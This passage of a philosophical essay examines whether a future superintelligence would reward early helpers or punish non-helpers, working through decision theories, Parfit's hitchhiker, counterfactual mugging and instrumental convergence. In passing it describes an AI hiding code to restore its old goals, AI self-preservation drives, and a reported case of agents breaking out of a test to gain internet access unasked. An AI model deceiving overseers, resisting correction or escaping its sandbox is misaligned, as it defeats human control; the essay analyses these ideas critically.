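Even a change of goals that convinces the programmers may not last, because, as Miller and colleagues mention, an AI could hide a program that would later restore its old goals. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* raises a different worry, that a young AI's sincere promise might not bind the superintelligence it becomes. The essay compares this to a promise made at age four, which most adults would not feel obliged to keep, though it warns against taking the comparison too far.

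People present at the right time could act on the woman's behalf. The programmers might refuse to run the AI unless it adopted the goal of repaying early donors, or they might build that goal in from the start, much as a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Much like a shareholder, the woman would then be relying on the developers' intentions and skill, and her reasons for expecting a return would be ordinary causal ones. Developers who wanted to raise money would have an obvious reason to build in rewards. Penalties for people who had kept their money would be harder to justify to anyone, including the donors. In either case the AI would follow through because its makers had given it that goal, whereas the general argument is supposed to apply to an AI with almost any goals.

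### Gratitude and anger

People often return favours and take revenge when it brings them nothing. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can serve as commitments. In one of his examples, a thief wants a man's $200 briefcase. Going to court would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so if he is coolly rational, he will let the theft go. If he is known for losing his temper and suing whatever the cost, the thief leaves the briefcase alone. His temper protects him as long as others know about it beforehand. Frank thought they often would, because feelings show in faces and voices and are hard to fake. Guilt can make promises believable in much the same way.

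A superintelligence that felt gratitude might repay the woman without considering what it would gain. But Frank's explanation depends on a long history of people reading one another's feelings, which an AI does not share. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* compares honour to curiosity. A capable AI will look for new information when that is useful, but it needn't have the kind of curiosity that makes people enjoy murder mysteries. Similarly, it could keep its word when that is useful without having anything like human honour.

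According to the essay, weaker AIs may keep deals if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. The essay predicts that this will break down in a superintelligence, and that any surviving taste for promise-keeping would be distorted, much as people love ice cream because of tastes that evolved for other foods. Developers who set out to train an AI to be grateful might have more success than the essay predicts.

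Even if they did, the AI's gratitude could not have influenced the woman unless she could foresee it, and she had no face or voice to go by. Human feelings would also support the argument for reward better than the argument for punishment. People feel grateful to those who helped them and angry with those who harmed them. Suppose the woman's neighbour also foresaw the AI, but spent his $1,000 on a new kitchen. He did the AI no harm, so if its feelings were anything like ours, it might not be angry with him.

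## Choosing a policy rather than a single act

Under policy-based decision theories, the superintelligence could have a reason to repay the woman her $1,000 even if it had no rivals to impress, no sense of gratitude and no built-in goal of repaying donors. Defenders of these theories usually argue for this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a traveller whom a driver finds in the desert.

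### Parfit's hitchhiker

The traveller will die if he stays in the desert. The driver offers to take him to the city if he will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She cannot make him pay once they arrive, but she can tell whether someone is lying 99 per cent of the time. She takes him only if she believes he will pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, staying in the desert would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

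A causal decision theorist sees nothing to gain by paying once he is safe in the city. But he can work this out in the desert, so he cannot honestly say he will pay, and the driver nearly always leaves him there. The table compares him with a traveller who would pay.

| What he would do in the city | Driver takes him | Driver leaves him | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 99% chance, loses $1,000 | 1% chance, loses $1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
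| Keep the money | 1% chance, loses nothing | 99% chance, loses $1,000,000 | −$990,000 |

On average, the traveller who would pay is $979,010 better off than one who wouldn't. With these sums, paying would still be the better policy if the driver were a much worse judge, as long as she was right about each kind of traveller more than 50.025 per cent of the time. But if she picked up half the travellers she met, regardless of whether they would pay, her tracking would be zero, and being someone who pays would cost $500 on average.

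Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. The agent can see the million and must decide whether to take the other $1,000 as well. Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that morality may explain the difference, since a traveller who keeps the fare betrays someone who saved his life. An argument about superintelligence can't rely on moral feeling, because it has to work even for a traveller who would betray anyone.

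One of their arguments for paying starts from a binding contract. In the desert, even a causal decision theorist would gladly sign a contract that forced him to pay. If it is rational to bind oneself, they argue, it should also be rational to act predictably as if one were bound. They think this argument is persuasive because of a simpler one, which is that agents who would pay do better on average.

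### The superintelligence as the traveller

In the argument about rewards, the woman is the driver and the superintelligence is the traveller. She helps first and cannot force the superintelligence to reward her, and the reward might be small compared with the benefit of her help.

The new version differs mainly in lacking the driver's ability to read her passenger. The driver can question him and watch his face, so a traveller who would pay has a 99 per cent chance of rescue and one who would not has a 1 per cent chance. Her tracking is the difference between them, 0.98. The woman is trying to predict an AI that does not exist yet, from general arguments about what it might be like.

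The driver also states her price, whereas the woman sets hers privately, so the AI has to work out whether her gift depended on repayment at all. If she would have given the money anyway because she cared about the future, she is like a driver who picks up everybody, and the AI has no reason of this kind to pay her. This would rule out many sincere donors, who are probably the people a grateful AI would most want to reward.

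Penalties fit the story less well. The traveller can punish a driver who leaves him in the desert only if somebody else rescues him and he then tracks her down. Punishing such drivers might be a good policy if the prospect of it made drivers stop. But it has already failed with this driver, and she gave him no help that he could repay.

### How each theory reaches "pay"

Timeless decision theory treats the traveller's choice and the driver's prediction as results of the same computation. The driver runs it, more or less accurately, in the desert, before the traveller runs it in the city. So he asks what result the computation should give. If the result is "keep the money", she has probably predicted that and left him behind.

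Soares and Fallenstein explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that updateless decision theory combines this idea with one the philosopher David Gauthier had advocated earlier. The agent chooses a whole policy before taking account of anything it has observed. The traveller compares "pay if I reach the city" with "keep the money if I reach the city" as if he did not yet know whether he would get there. He then follows the better policy.

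They also describe an idealised program that reasons this way. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a proof that some policy leads to it. If the driver never makes a mistake, the traveller's best outcome is a free ride, but no policy provably leads to that. The next best is a ride that costs $1,000. The program finds a proof that paying leads to this outcome, and stops. Nobody could run the program, because it has to determine when no proof exists, but it makes the theory precise enough to test.

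Functional decision theory has a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is what the agent believes, G is a diagram of what depends on what, and x is what the agent has observed. V is how good the result is, and E is the average, weighted by probability. The term "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting one item in the diagram to a chosen value and working out what else changes. For each possible act, the agent supposes that its decision procedure, given these beliefs and this observation, yields that act. It works out how good the result would be, allowing for everything that depends on the procedure, including other people's predictions. It then picks the act with the best result.

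Causal decision theory uses a similar formula, but sets the physical act instead:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(act = a), x)

Changing the act doesn't change the driver's prediction. The x at the end also means that the traveller takes being in the city as given. Paying therefore costs him $1,000 and changes nothing else. In functional decision theory, he uses x only to pick the question, which is what his procedure should yield when he finds himself in the city. He imagines it yielding "keep the money", and in that case he probably never reached the city. So he pays, even though he is already standing beside the cash machine.

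Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has an accurate diagram, and say that working it out from evidence may be the largest open problem for their theory. A superintelligence would have this kind of reason to repay the woman only if its diagram had an arrow from its own decision procedure to what she expected years earlier. Without that arrow, it should keep the money under functional decision theory too.

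### Paying after losing the toss

The traveller gets a ride for his money, but Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case in which the person who pays gets nothing. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people will do, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would hand over the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and you had not heard of the game before the toss, so you could not have committed in advance to paying.

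Before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing was worth nothing. Updateless decision theory therefore says to pay. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal decision theory says to refuse, and timeless decision theory does not seem to give a definite answer.

A commenter on Nesov's post suggested a more ordinary version. A company is selling the last two tickets in a lottery, one of which must win $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob spends $100 on one of them for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay him back, and the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But another commenter pointed out that you will want to stay friends with Bob, and you have no such reason to pay Omega.

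The two cases correspond roughly to rewards and penalties. If the woman gave money because she correctly expected repayment, the superintelligence that repays her is like the traveller, who is paying for help he received. When it penalises her neighbour, who spent his $1,000 on a kitchen, it is closer to someone paying Omega, because the policy did not get him to help. The policy may have persuaded other people to help, and the superintelligence could count that as the benefit. Otherwise the policy benefits it only in histories that did not happen, and it would have to care about those histories to have a reason to penalise him.

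Another commenter imagined No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Let p be the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about one in three. A superintelligence choosing a policy would face a similar trade-off, since some people might help only an AI that they expected to penalise nobody. It would have to weigh the donations its policy deterred against those it brought in.

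### Dispositions and acts

Parfit thought it could be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In one of his examples, a man facing an armed robber takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. On this view, the traveller should, if he can, make himself into someone who pays, even though paying will be irrational.

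Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory, because people who follow it get more of what they want. They add that it would be odd if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory of rational choice from their children to keep them from doing worse by following it. But Parfit could share the parents' pleasure without accepting the conclusion, because the fact that it is good to be a certain kind of person does not settle whether each thing such a person does is rational.

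Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, sharpens the disagreement. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You need not drink it, and by the afternoon the money will already be in your account. Kavka thought a rational person could not win the money, because she knows she will have no reason to drink the toxin when the time comes and so cannot intend to. Gauthier thought she could form the intention, and that it would then be rational to drink, because drinking is part of a plan that makes her life go better.

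The billionaire is paying for an intention, though, while the driver wants the traveller to actually pay. If the traveller could sincerely intend to pay and then change his mind, a driver who could detect only intentions would take him and lose her fare. Similarly, the woman's expectation has to depend on what the superintelligence finally does, not just on what it plans at some earlier stage.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier added a test that separates promises from threats. One should carry out a plan only if one still expects to do better than if one had never adopted it. The traveller's plan to pay passes, since without it he would probably have died in the desert. Carrying out a threat that has failed does not pass, because punishing the other person leaves the threatener worse off than if he had made no threat. If a superintelligence reasoned like this about each person separately,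 it might repay the woman but would leave her neighbour alone.

An AI with a firm disposition to repay donors will repay them whether or not philosophers would call its conduct rational, so that question hardly matters for the fourth premise. But if Parfit is right, good reasoning alone would not lead the AI to repay them. The disposition would have to come from some other source, and the woman would have to be able to foresee that the AI would have it.

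### Two critics of functional decision theory

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If the predictor had expected the agent to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent knows all this. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will learn what she did.

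Under functional decision theory, she should take Left. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, because an agent who is certain what each act will bring should take the one with the best result. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a LessWrong reply to another critic, compares MacAskill's case to Parfit's hitchhiker and maintains that the theory wins in all fair problems. Taking Left does look good as a policy, because an agent who would take it saves $100 almost every time and has a one in a trillion trillion chance of losing her life. On these figures it is the better policy unless her life is worth more than $10²⁶, though that is unlikely to reassure an agent who can see the bomb.

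A superintelligence deciding whether to repay the woman would be in much the same position. The prediction is in the past, there may be nobody watching, and it knows that repaying her will only cost it money. Under MacAskill's principle, it should keep the money. The cost is trivial compared with a life, so the intuition against paying is much weaker here, but anyone who accepts the principle because of the bomb case should apply it to the woman too.

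MacAskill also argues that predictors seldom work through an agent's reasoning. Suppose Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. A predictor could then do better than chance by asking where people come from. Functional decision theory would presumably still recommend taking both boxes, because the link between nationality and choice is only a correlation. If the woman expects repayment because powerful people have often rewarded their early supporters, her prediction also rests on a correlation, and even an AI that followed functional decision theory would have no reason to repay her. She would have a stronger case if she had worked out what such an AI would conclude and had grounds to expect that kind of AI. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model of the agent weakens the connection between prediction and choice without removing it.

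MacAskill doubts that any fact settles which predictions count as models. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different algorithms if it means the same. He thinks the choice between these readings is arbitrary. If so, it may also be arbitrary whether the woman was modelling the AI or only guessing about it.

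The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he questions whether agents who follow the theory really do better. If both transparent boxes are full, a causal decision theorist leaves with $1,001,000 and a functional decision theorist with $1,000,000. The functional decision theorist does better only if one also counts how much more often she finds the boxes full. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent might want to count this, but he says the engineer could often get the same benefit by giving a causal decision theorist different desires. For example, a traveller who cared enough about keeping his word would pay the driver without a new theory of rational choice.

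In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure it would make him miserable. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist unhappily than not exist. So under the theory he should have a child, and he ends up with a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would have had. The LessWrong reply is that one can make any theory look bad by inventing someone who punishes its followers. That is a fair answer to some of Schwarz's examples, but in this one nobody punishes the man for following the theory. The case also uncomfortably resembles the argument about superintelligence, since in both an agent is supposed to accept a loss because its existence depended on someone's earlier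 decision.

Schwarz also worries about the theory's reliance on logically impossible suppositions. In ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility, including that the driver would have taken the traveller for free. Soares and Fallenstein found the same problem in their idealised program. Suppose the program analyses a simple machine that always picks the worst of three options. It can prove that the machine never picks the middle one, so it can also prove that picking it would bring the best outcome, and may then recommend it. They report that the flaw disappears when the program analyses its own choices, but they still consider the general problem unsolved.

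None of this has ended the debate. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, so academic philosophers have at least taken it seriously. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, describes the two sides as stuck, each refusing to give up its intuitions. Its title suggests treating the theory as one about which commitments to make, a compromise Parfit could probably accept.

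### What a causal agent would change about itself

Soares and Fallenstein show that a superintelligence that started out with causal decision theory would only partly rewrite itself into a policy-based agent, even if policy-based agents do better. Rewriting itself therefore may not remove the need to settle which decision theory is right.

Suppose an agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Under causal decision theory, the agent should rewrite itself before the copying so that it will cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. If it misses that chance, each copy can still rewrite itself afterwards, but neither does, because each regards the other as a separate agent that its own choice cannot affect. Both therefore defect and get 1.

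A causal agent that rewrites itself therefore comes to handle predictions well if they are based on what it is like after the change, but it still does badly in problems that began earlier. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case they call retro-blackmail. A researcher has obtained a copy of the agent's original code and can predict the agent perfectly. She can release a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, and only a $100 million payment from the agent would stop it. She will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. Before she decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it could never pay.

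| What she predicted from the original code | Agent makes itself unable to pay | Agent stays able to pay |
|---|---|---|
| It will pay, so she releases the virus | −$150 million | −$100 million |
| It will not pay, so she does nothing | 0 | 0 |

A causal agent treats her prediction as fixed, because nothing it does now can change the code she already has. So staying able to pay can't leave it worse off, and may save it $50 million. If it is sure she has predicted payment, it would even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten. She can foresee this from the original code, so she releases the virus and collects her $100 million. An updateless agent treats her prediction as depending on its own choice, so it makes sure it will not pay. She foresees this and doesn't release the virus, so the agent loses nothing.

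Like the researcher, everyone who anticipated the agent formed their expectations before it existed, and so before it could rewrite itself. Years before anyone started writing the AI's code, the woman gave her $1,000. A superintelligence that began with causal decision theory might make itself a reliable partner for anyone who dealt with it afterwards, but it would still see no reason to repay her or penalise her neighbour.

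This rules out what looks like the easiest way to support the fourth premise. A capable agent would want others to be able to rely on it, and a young AI might have good reason to want this soon. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether an AI will cooperate with them. A causal agent would want to become trustworthy before the programmers next examined it. But that gives it a reason to be reliable only from then on, and the premise requires it to be reliable towards people who acted before it existed.

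### Where a policy-based AI could come from

An AI might choose by policy from the start because its designers built it that way. *The Hour I First Believed*, an essay presented as April Fools' Day speculation, retells Nesov's case with a payment of $5 and a possible prize of $1 million. It suggests that anyone designing an AI would probably want it to pay, since before the toss that policy is worth almost $500,000. This is a good reason to prepare an AI for coin tosses that haven't happened yet, but a much weaker reason to make it repay people who have already given. A designer who takes the past as fixed gains nothing from having it repay them, unless she is still trying to raise money.

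So the designer would have to accept a policy-based theory herself, or care about the donors for some other reason. Soares and Fallenstein want AIs to use something better than causal decision theory, partly because that theory leaves them open to blackmail. A developer who agreed might, perhaps without thinking about donors at all, build an AI that also treated as binding what people had expected of it before it existed.

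An AI could also be persuaded by argument to adopt functional decision theory, as some people have been. But understanding the theory doesn't commit anyone to following it. MacAskill and Schwarz understand it well enough to criticise it in detail. To adopt it in full, an agent that follows causal decision theory would need to change its mind about what makes a choice rational, and nobody can say with much confidence whether greater intelligence makes that more likely.

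Training might also produce an AI that follows no single decision theory. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, sees no inherent reason to expect an advanced AI to use one coherent theory in every situation. He also argues that a very capable system could keep choosing badly in rare cases if this seldom affected its ordinary work. How an AI treats people who foresaw it would rarely affect its performance on ordinary tasks, so training might not push it either way. It could reason like the grateful traveller in one negotiation and like a causal decision theorist in the next, and the woman would then have very little basis for predicting what it would do.

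## Does the agent value what coercion would bring it?

Suppose the superintelligence chooses by policy and treats what the woman expected years earlier as depending on how it decides now. It still needs a reason to care whether she gave the $1,000. The argument's second premise is that it has one, and the worked example assumed this by setting V, the value to the agent of arriving a day sooner, at 1,000 units.

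Roko could assume a large V because he was writing about a benevolent AI that had people to save. Later versions of the argument often drop the benevolence but keep the large V, on the grounds that any AI would obviously want to exist. But whether an AI wants to exist depends on its goals, and the general argument is supposed to work for an AI whose goals nobody knows.

### Sooner, likelier or richer

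A gift like the woman's could help the agent by getting it built sooner, making it more likely to be built at all, or giving it more resources to start with.

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips arrives at the beginning of 2050. If it wants to make a million of them and then stop, starting a day earlier is worth nothing to it, because it ends up with the same million. If it wants to make as many as possible before the end of 2100, the extra day adds to about 18,600 others and is worth having. If it wants to make as many as possible ever, and has a billion years to do it, the extra day adds about one part in 365 billion.

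A better chance of existing could be worth far more, since everything the AI will do depends on it. Even an AI that wants only a million paperclips might see a great difference between a world with them and a world without them. But that difference counts as a gain only if the AI compares its own world with one where nobody built it, and cares what happens in that other world.

When Alice left Bob money, she gave him extra resources, which make almost any goal easier to reach. But a superintelligence would probably grow fast enough to make up the difference. If it starts with $1 million and doubles what it has every year, another $1,000 puts it about half a day ahead. If it starts with more or grows faster, the lead is even shorter. So extra resources mostly amount to an earlier start, unless they include something the AI could not get later, such as tissue from a species that has since died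 out.

Her gift is also small compared with what such projects cost. If a project spends $10 billion a year, and progress is proportional to spending, $1,000 makes the AI arrive about three seconds sooner. That would matter very little to most AIs with a billion years ahead of them, though it may still be worth something to an AI that can repay her with a negligible share of what it owns.

### An agent that only looks ahead

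Some goals cover only what happens from now on. For example, an AI might want to make as many paperclips as it can, starting from its current situation. By the time it considers the woman's gift, it already exists and already has its resources. It doesn't see the possibility of never having been built as a loss, so none of the three gains has any value to it.

This is true even if the AI follows functional decision theory. A decision theory determines which outcomes depend on a choice, but not which of them are good, because that depends on the agent's goals. Schwarz's case of a man deciding whether to have a child shows the difference.

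The answer depends on the man preferring an unhappy life to never having been born, which *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes as part of the case. Suppose he values a childless life at 10, a life with a child at 2, and never having been born at 0. Suppose also that he would have had only a one in ten chance of being born if functional decision theory advised against having children. Having the child is then worth 2 and not having it is worth 0.1 × 10, or 1, so the theory tells him to have the child. But if he saw no loss in never having been born and valued that at 10 too, not having the child would be worth 10, and the theory would tell him not to have it.

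Defenders of the theory can argue that the son's choice is linked to his father's. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* makes a similar argument about MacAskill's bomb, where the predictor's model of the agent has already made whatever decision she makes. Even if the link holds, it gives the son a reason to have the child only if he minds never having been born.

Nobody knows how common forward-looking goals would be among superintelligences, but they don't seem far-fetched. Developers give AIs tasks to do after switching them on. An AI that came to value doing those tasks well might not value having been switched on earlier.

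A grateful AI would repay the woman because it values repaying helpers as an end in itself. Suppose it values repaying her at 5 units and the resources it gives up at 2. Repaying her is then a net gain of 3, even if her gift made no difference to when the AI arrived and she never expected anything back. But the general argument needs the AI to have an instrumental reason, which means repaying her in order to achieve something else.

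### Worlds that never happened

An AI with wider concerns might judge its policy by how well that policy does across all the worlds that were possible before anyone built the AI. For example, a paperclip maximiser, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, might consider two worlds that were equally likely beforehand. In the first, people build the AI regardless of what they expect it to do. In the second, they build it only if they expect it to reward its helpers, and they predict its behaviour perfectly. In either world, if the AI exists, it can make 1,000 paperclips, and rewarding its helpers uses up the material for 20 of them.

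| Policy | First world | Second world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward helpers | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Ignore helpers | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

Before the AI knows which world it is in, rewarding helpers is better by 480 paperclips. Suppose it then learns that it is in the first world, where it would have existed anyway. Rewarding its helpers now means giving up 20 paperclips, and the whole benefit is in a world that never came about. The AI is in much the same position as someone asked to pay Omega after losing the toss. If it values only paperclips that really exist, it should keep the 20. It should reward its helpers if it gives paperclips in the other world more than about 2 per cent of the weight it gives real ones.

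In the second world the AI is more like the traveller who has reached the city, since it exists only because people expected it to follow through. But it can see that it exists. A world without it can affect its decision only if the AI still counts the paperclips missing from that world as a loss.

An agent that ignores worlds that didn't happen isn't obviously reasoning badly, and may just want different things from an agent that counts them. If every possible result of a chance event occurs in some branch of the universe, as Roko's lottery scheme assumed, then an AI that wants paperclips anywhere could count those in other branches just as it counts those on a distant planet. If only one world is real, the AI would be giving up real paperclips for imaginary ones. Updateless decision theory comes close to building in concern for other worlds, because it has the agent rank policies as if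 it did not yet know which world it was in.

The example also assumes an even chance that the AI's existence depends on the rewards. Given the resources the rewards use in the example, rewarding helpers is the better policy only if that chance was above 2 per cent beforehand. Companies and governments have many other reasons to build AI, and very few people seem to be working on it in the hope that it will repay them. But a superintelligence might be able to reward a handful of donors with a billionth of its resources, in which case any chance above one in a billion would be enough. This is the most favourable case for the argument, at least for rewards. It requires an AI that values what happens in worlds other than its own and has a great deal to gain in them.

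### If a similar AI was coming anyway

That gain shrinks if someone else would have built a similar AI. In the table, the world without the AI contains no paperclips. Suppose instead that if the woman's project failed, a rival would build another paperclip maximiser a little later, which would make 990 paperclips and reward nobody. The 0 in the table becomes 990. Ignoring helpers now averages 995 paperclips, 15 more than rewarding them. The AI wants paperclips and doesn't care which AI makes them, so it has no reason to give up 20 to be the one that does.

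If the rival's AI would have wanted staples, the 0 stays and the gain is as large as before. An AI with unusual goals therefore has more to gain from existing than one whose goals many other AIs would have shared. But if the woman's $1,000 speeds up the whole field, it brings the staple maximiser and the paperclip maximiser forward equally, without changing the chance of ending up with paperclips. The paperclip maximiser owes her something only if she backed it against the alternatives, and hardly anyone would do that on purpose.

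For a benevolent AI, the value of what coercion would bring depends on what would have happened otherwise. If another benevolent AI would have arrived a month later and looked after people just as well, the gain is whatever people would have lost in that month. If the alternative was an AI that harmed people, or that nobody survived, the gain is enormous.

### What a benevolent AI would want from people

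In the forum version of Roko's argument, about 150,000 people die for each day the AI is delayed. If the AI could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, then $1,000 that might bring it three seconds sooner would save about five people. Repaying the woman would cost little compared with that benefit, so a benevolent AI that chose by policy could have a good reason to do it.

The same arithmetic can seem to justify penalties. In the worked example, full expectation brought the agent's arrival forward by two days and tracking was 0.5, so being an AI that follows through brings it forward by one day and saves 150,000 lives. If 450 people had foreseen the AI and not helped, penalising them would be worthwhile as long as the AI counted the harm to each as less than about 333 deaths.

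But a benevolent AI could also use rewards. If rewarding the 50 people who helped would bring the AI's creation forward by the same two days, it could save as many lives without harming anyone. Penalties would have to achieve enough beyond what rewards could to outweigh the harm they cause. That harm would include the distress of everyone who worried about a penalty, even people the AI would never have penalised. Such distress can arise long before the AI exists. Roko, for example, reported that one person at the institute was distressed.

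Speed may also be the wrong thing for it to want, although a benevolent AI that cared about possible future people would seem to have an overwhelming reason to arrive early. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives are lost by delaying the settlement of other star systems. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10¹³. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives worth living. If people could live as computer simulations, the figure would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

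Bostrom argues instead that utilitarians who care about all possible future people should put reducing existential risk far ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically affect last for years or decades. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, one percent of that time is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years.

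On these figures, hurrying the AI along by two days would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of permanent failure by more than about one in 180 billion. Frightening or bribing AI developers into working faster could easily raise the risk by more than that. A benevolent AI with this outlook might want people to have been careful. It might look more kindly on someone who had persuaded a company to spend another year on testing than on the woman, if her money only sped things up.

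This is a serious objection to the version of the argument about daily deaths, but less so to what Roko originally wrote. His donors were supposed to give money to reduce existential risk, which is what Bostrom recommends. For an AI that cares about the whole future, even a very slight reduction in that risk would be worth more than any plausible gain in speed, so V would be larger than in the forum version. The AI might then have a strong interest in donors, but only in those whose projects really did make a good outcome more likely. A donor in 2010 could not have been sure which projects those were, and some well-meant projects may have raised the risk.

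Utilitarians who care only about people who already exist, or will exist anyway, reach a different answer. Bostrom calls their position the person-affecting view. For them, humanity has to settle the stars soon enough that people alive today live to benefit. They should therefore give speed more weight and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe.

Much later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked through this view in detail. He puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching it now raises life expectancy if

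(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If further safety work would reduce the risk, waiting can be better, but for most of the values he tries the best delay is at most a few years.

A rough calculation shows the gap between the two views. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is a little under 1 per cent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of about a year when only existing people count, but 10 million years when every possible future person counts.

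Olle Häggström, who worked with Miller on AIs that rewrite their goals, disagrees with Bostrom's case for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls arguing for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom models. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations and unusual decision theories, so his paper doesn't show what a superintelligence that considered them would want.

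It is hard to say what even a benevolent AI would hope people had done. It might want haste if it cared mostly about people alive at the time, but it would probably want caution if it cared about everyone who might ever live, in which case the effect of the woman's gift could count against her.

### Whether it would punish anyone

Roko thought an AI following coherent extrapolated volition might penalise people who had not given enough. In the explanation quoted by LessWrong, Yudkowsky called it "obvious" that no such AI would do that.

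Roko and Yudkowsky were partly talking about different things. Roko imagined a utilitarian AI, whereas coherent extrapolated volition is supposed to reflect what people value after careful thought, and most people value fairness as well as welfare. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky refused to call the AI in Roko's story friendly, or even utilitarian, because threats and cruelty go against common human values.

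People accept some penalties for failing to help, such as fines for not paying taxes and, in some countries, punishment for walking past someone in danger. But most legal systems don't punish people for breaking a rule that didn't exist when they acted. The donors Roko worried about had no published rule to follow, only a blogger's guess about what an AI might want. An AI that drew its values from humanity's considered judgments would probably find that guess a poor basis for punishing anyone.

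Roko might answer that considered judgments can surprise us, since some of today's moral views would have shocked many people in 1700. Perhaps humanity would decide on reflection that a few unfair penalties were justified if they saved enough lives. This is possible, and the opposite isn't obvious, because nobody has worked out what the procedure would recommend. But reformers over the past few centuries have mostly made punishment milder, so it would be odd if further reflection led people to punish strangers for not donating their savings.

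A benevolent AI might more plausibly treat its early supporters a little better than everyone else. For example, it could cure everyone's illnesses but start with the people who had helped it. On Frankfurt's test, this would be an offer, not a threat. But an AI that cared equally about everybody might prefer to start with the sickest people.

### Wanting to exist

People who think that V must be large often appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. Steve Omohundro listed several of these in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), including self-preservation, protecting one's goals from change, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Bostrom developed the idea further. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot asked to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched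 off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

One reply is that if existing helps achieve nearly any goal, nearly every AI would value whatever made it more likely to exist. On this view, people who foresaw the AI could count on this without knowing anything else about its goals.

This reasoning fails for the coffee robot, which wants to stay switched on because it still has to fetch the coffee. It can't change when someone switched it on, and wishing they had done so earlier won't help it reach the café. Self-preservation is useful to an agent because it can still affect whether it survives. An agent that considers only the future can therefore strongly want to keep existing without valuing the fact that it came into existence.

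In August 2026, researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research reported on a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had broken out of a test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, later said that the agents had worked hard to get themselves better internet access, often reasoning that it might be generally useful to the group. Nobody had asked them to do this, so it is some evidence that AIs can seek widely useful means on their own. But the agents were preparing for future work, and nothing in Cotra's account suggests that they cared how they had come to exist.

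Philosophers also dispute how strong the general case for instrumental convergence is. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results that people have used to support it. He discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and a 2021 one by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Even if those results survive his criticisms, they concern what an agent would do once it exists, so they can't show that it would value its own creation.

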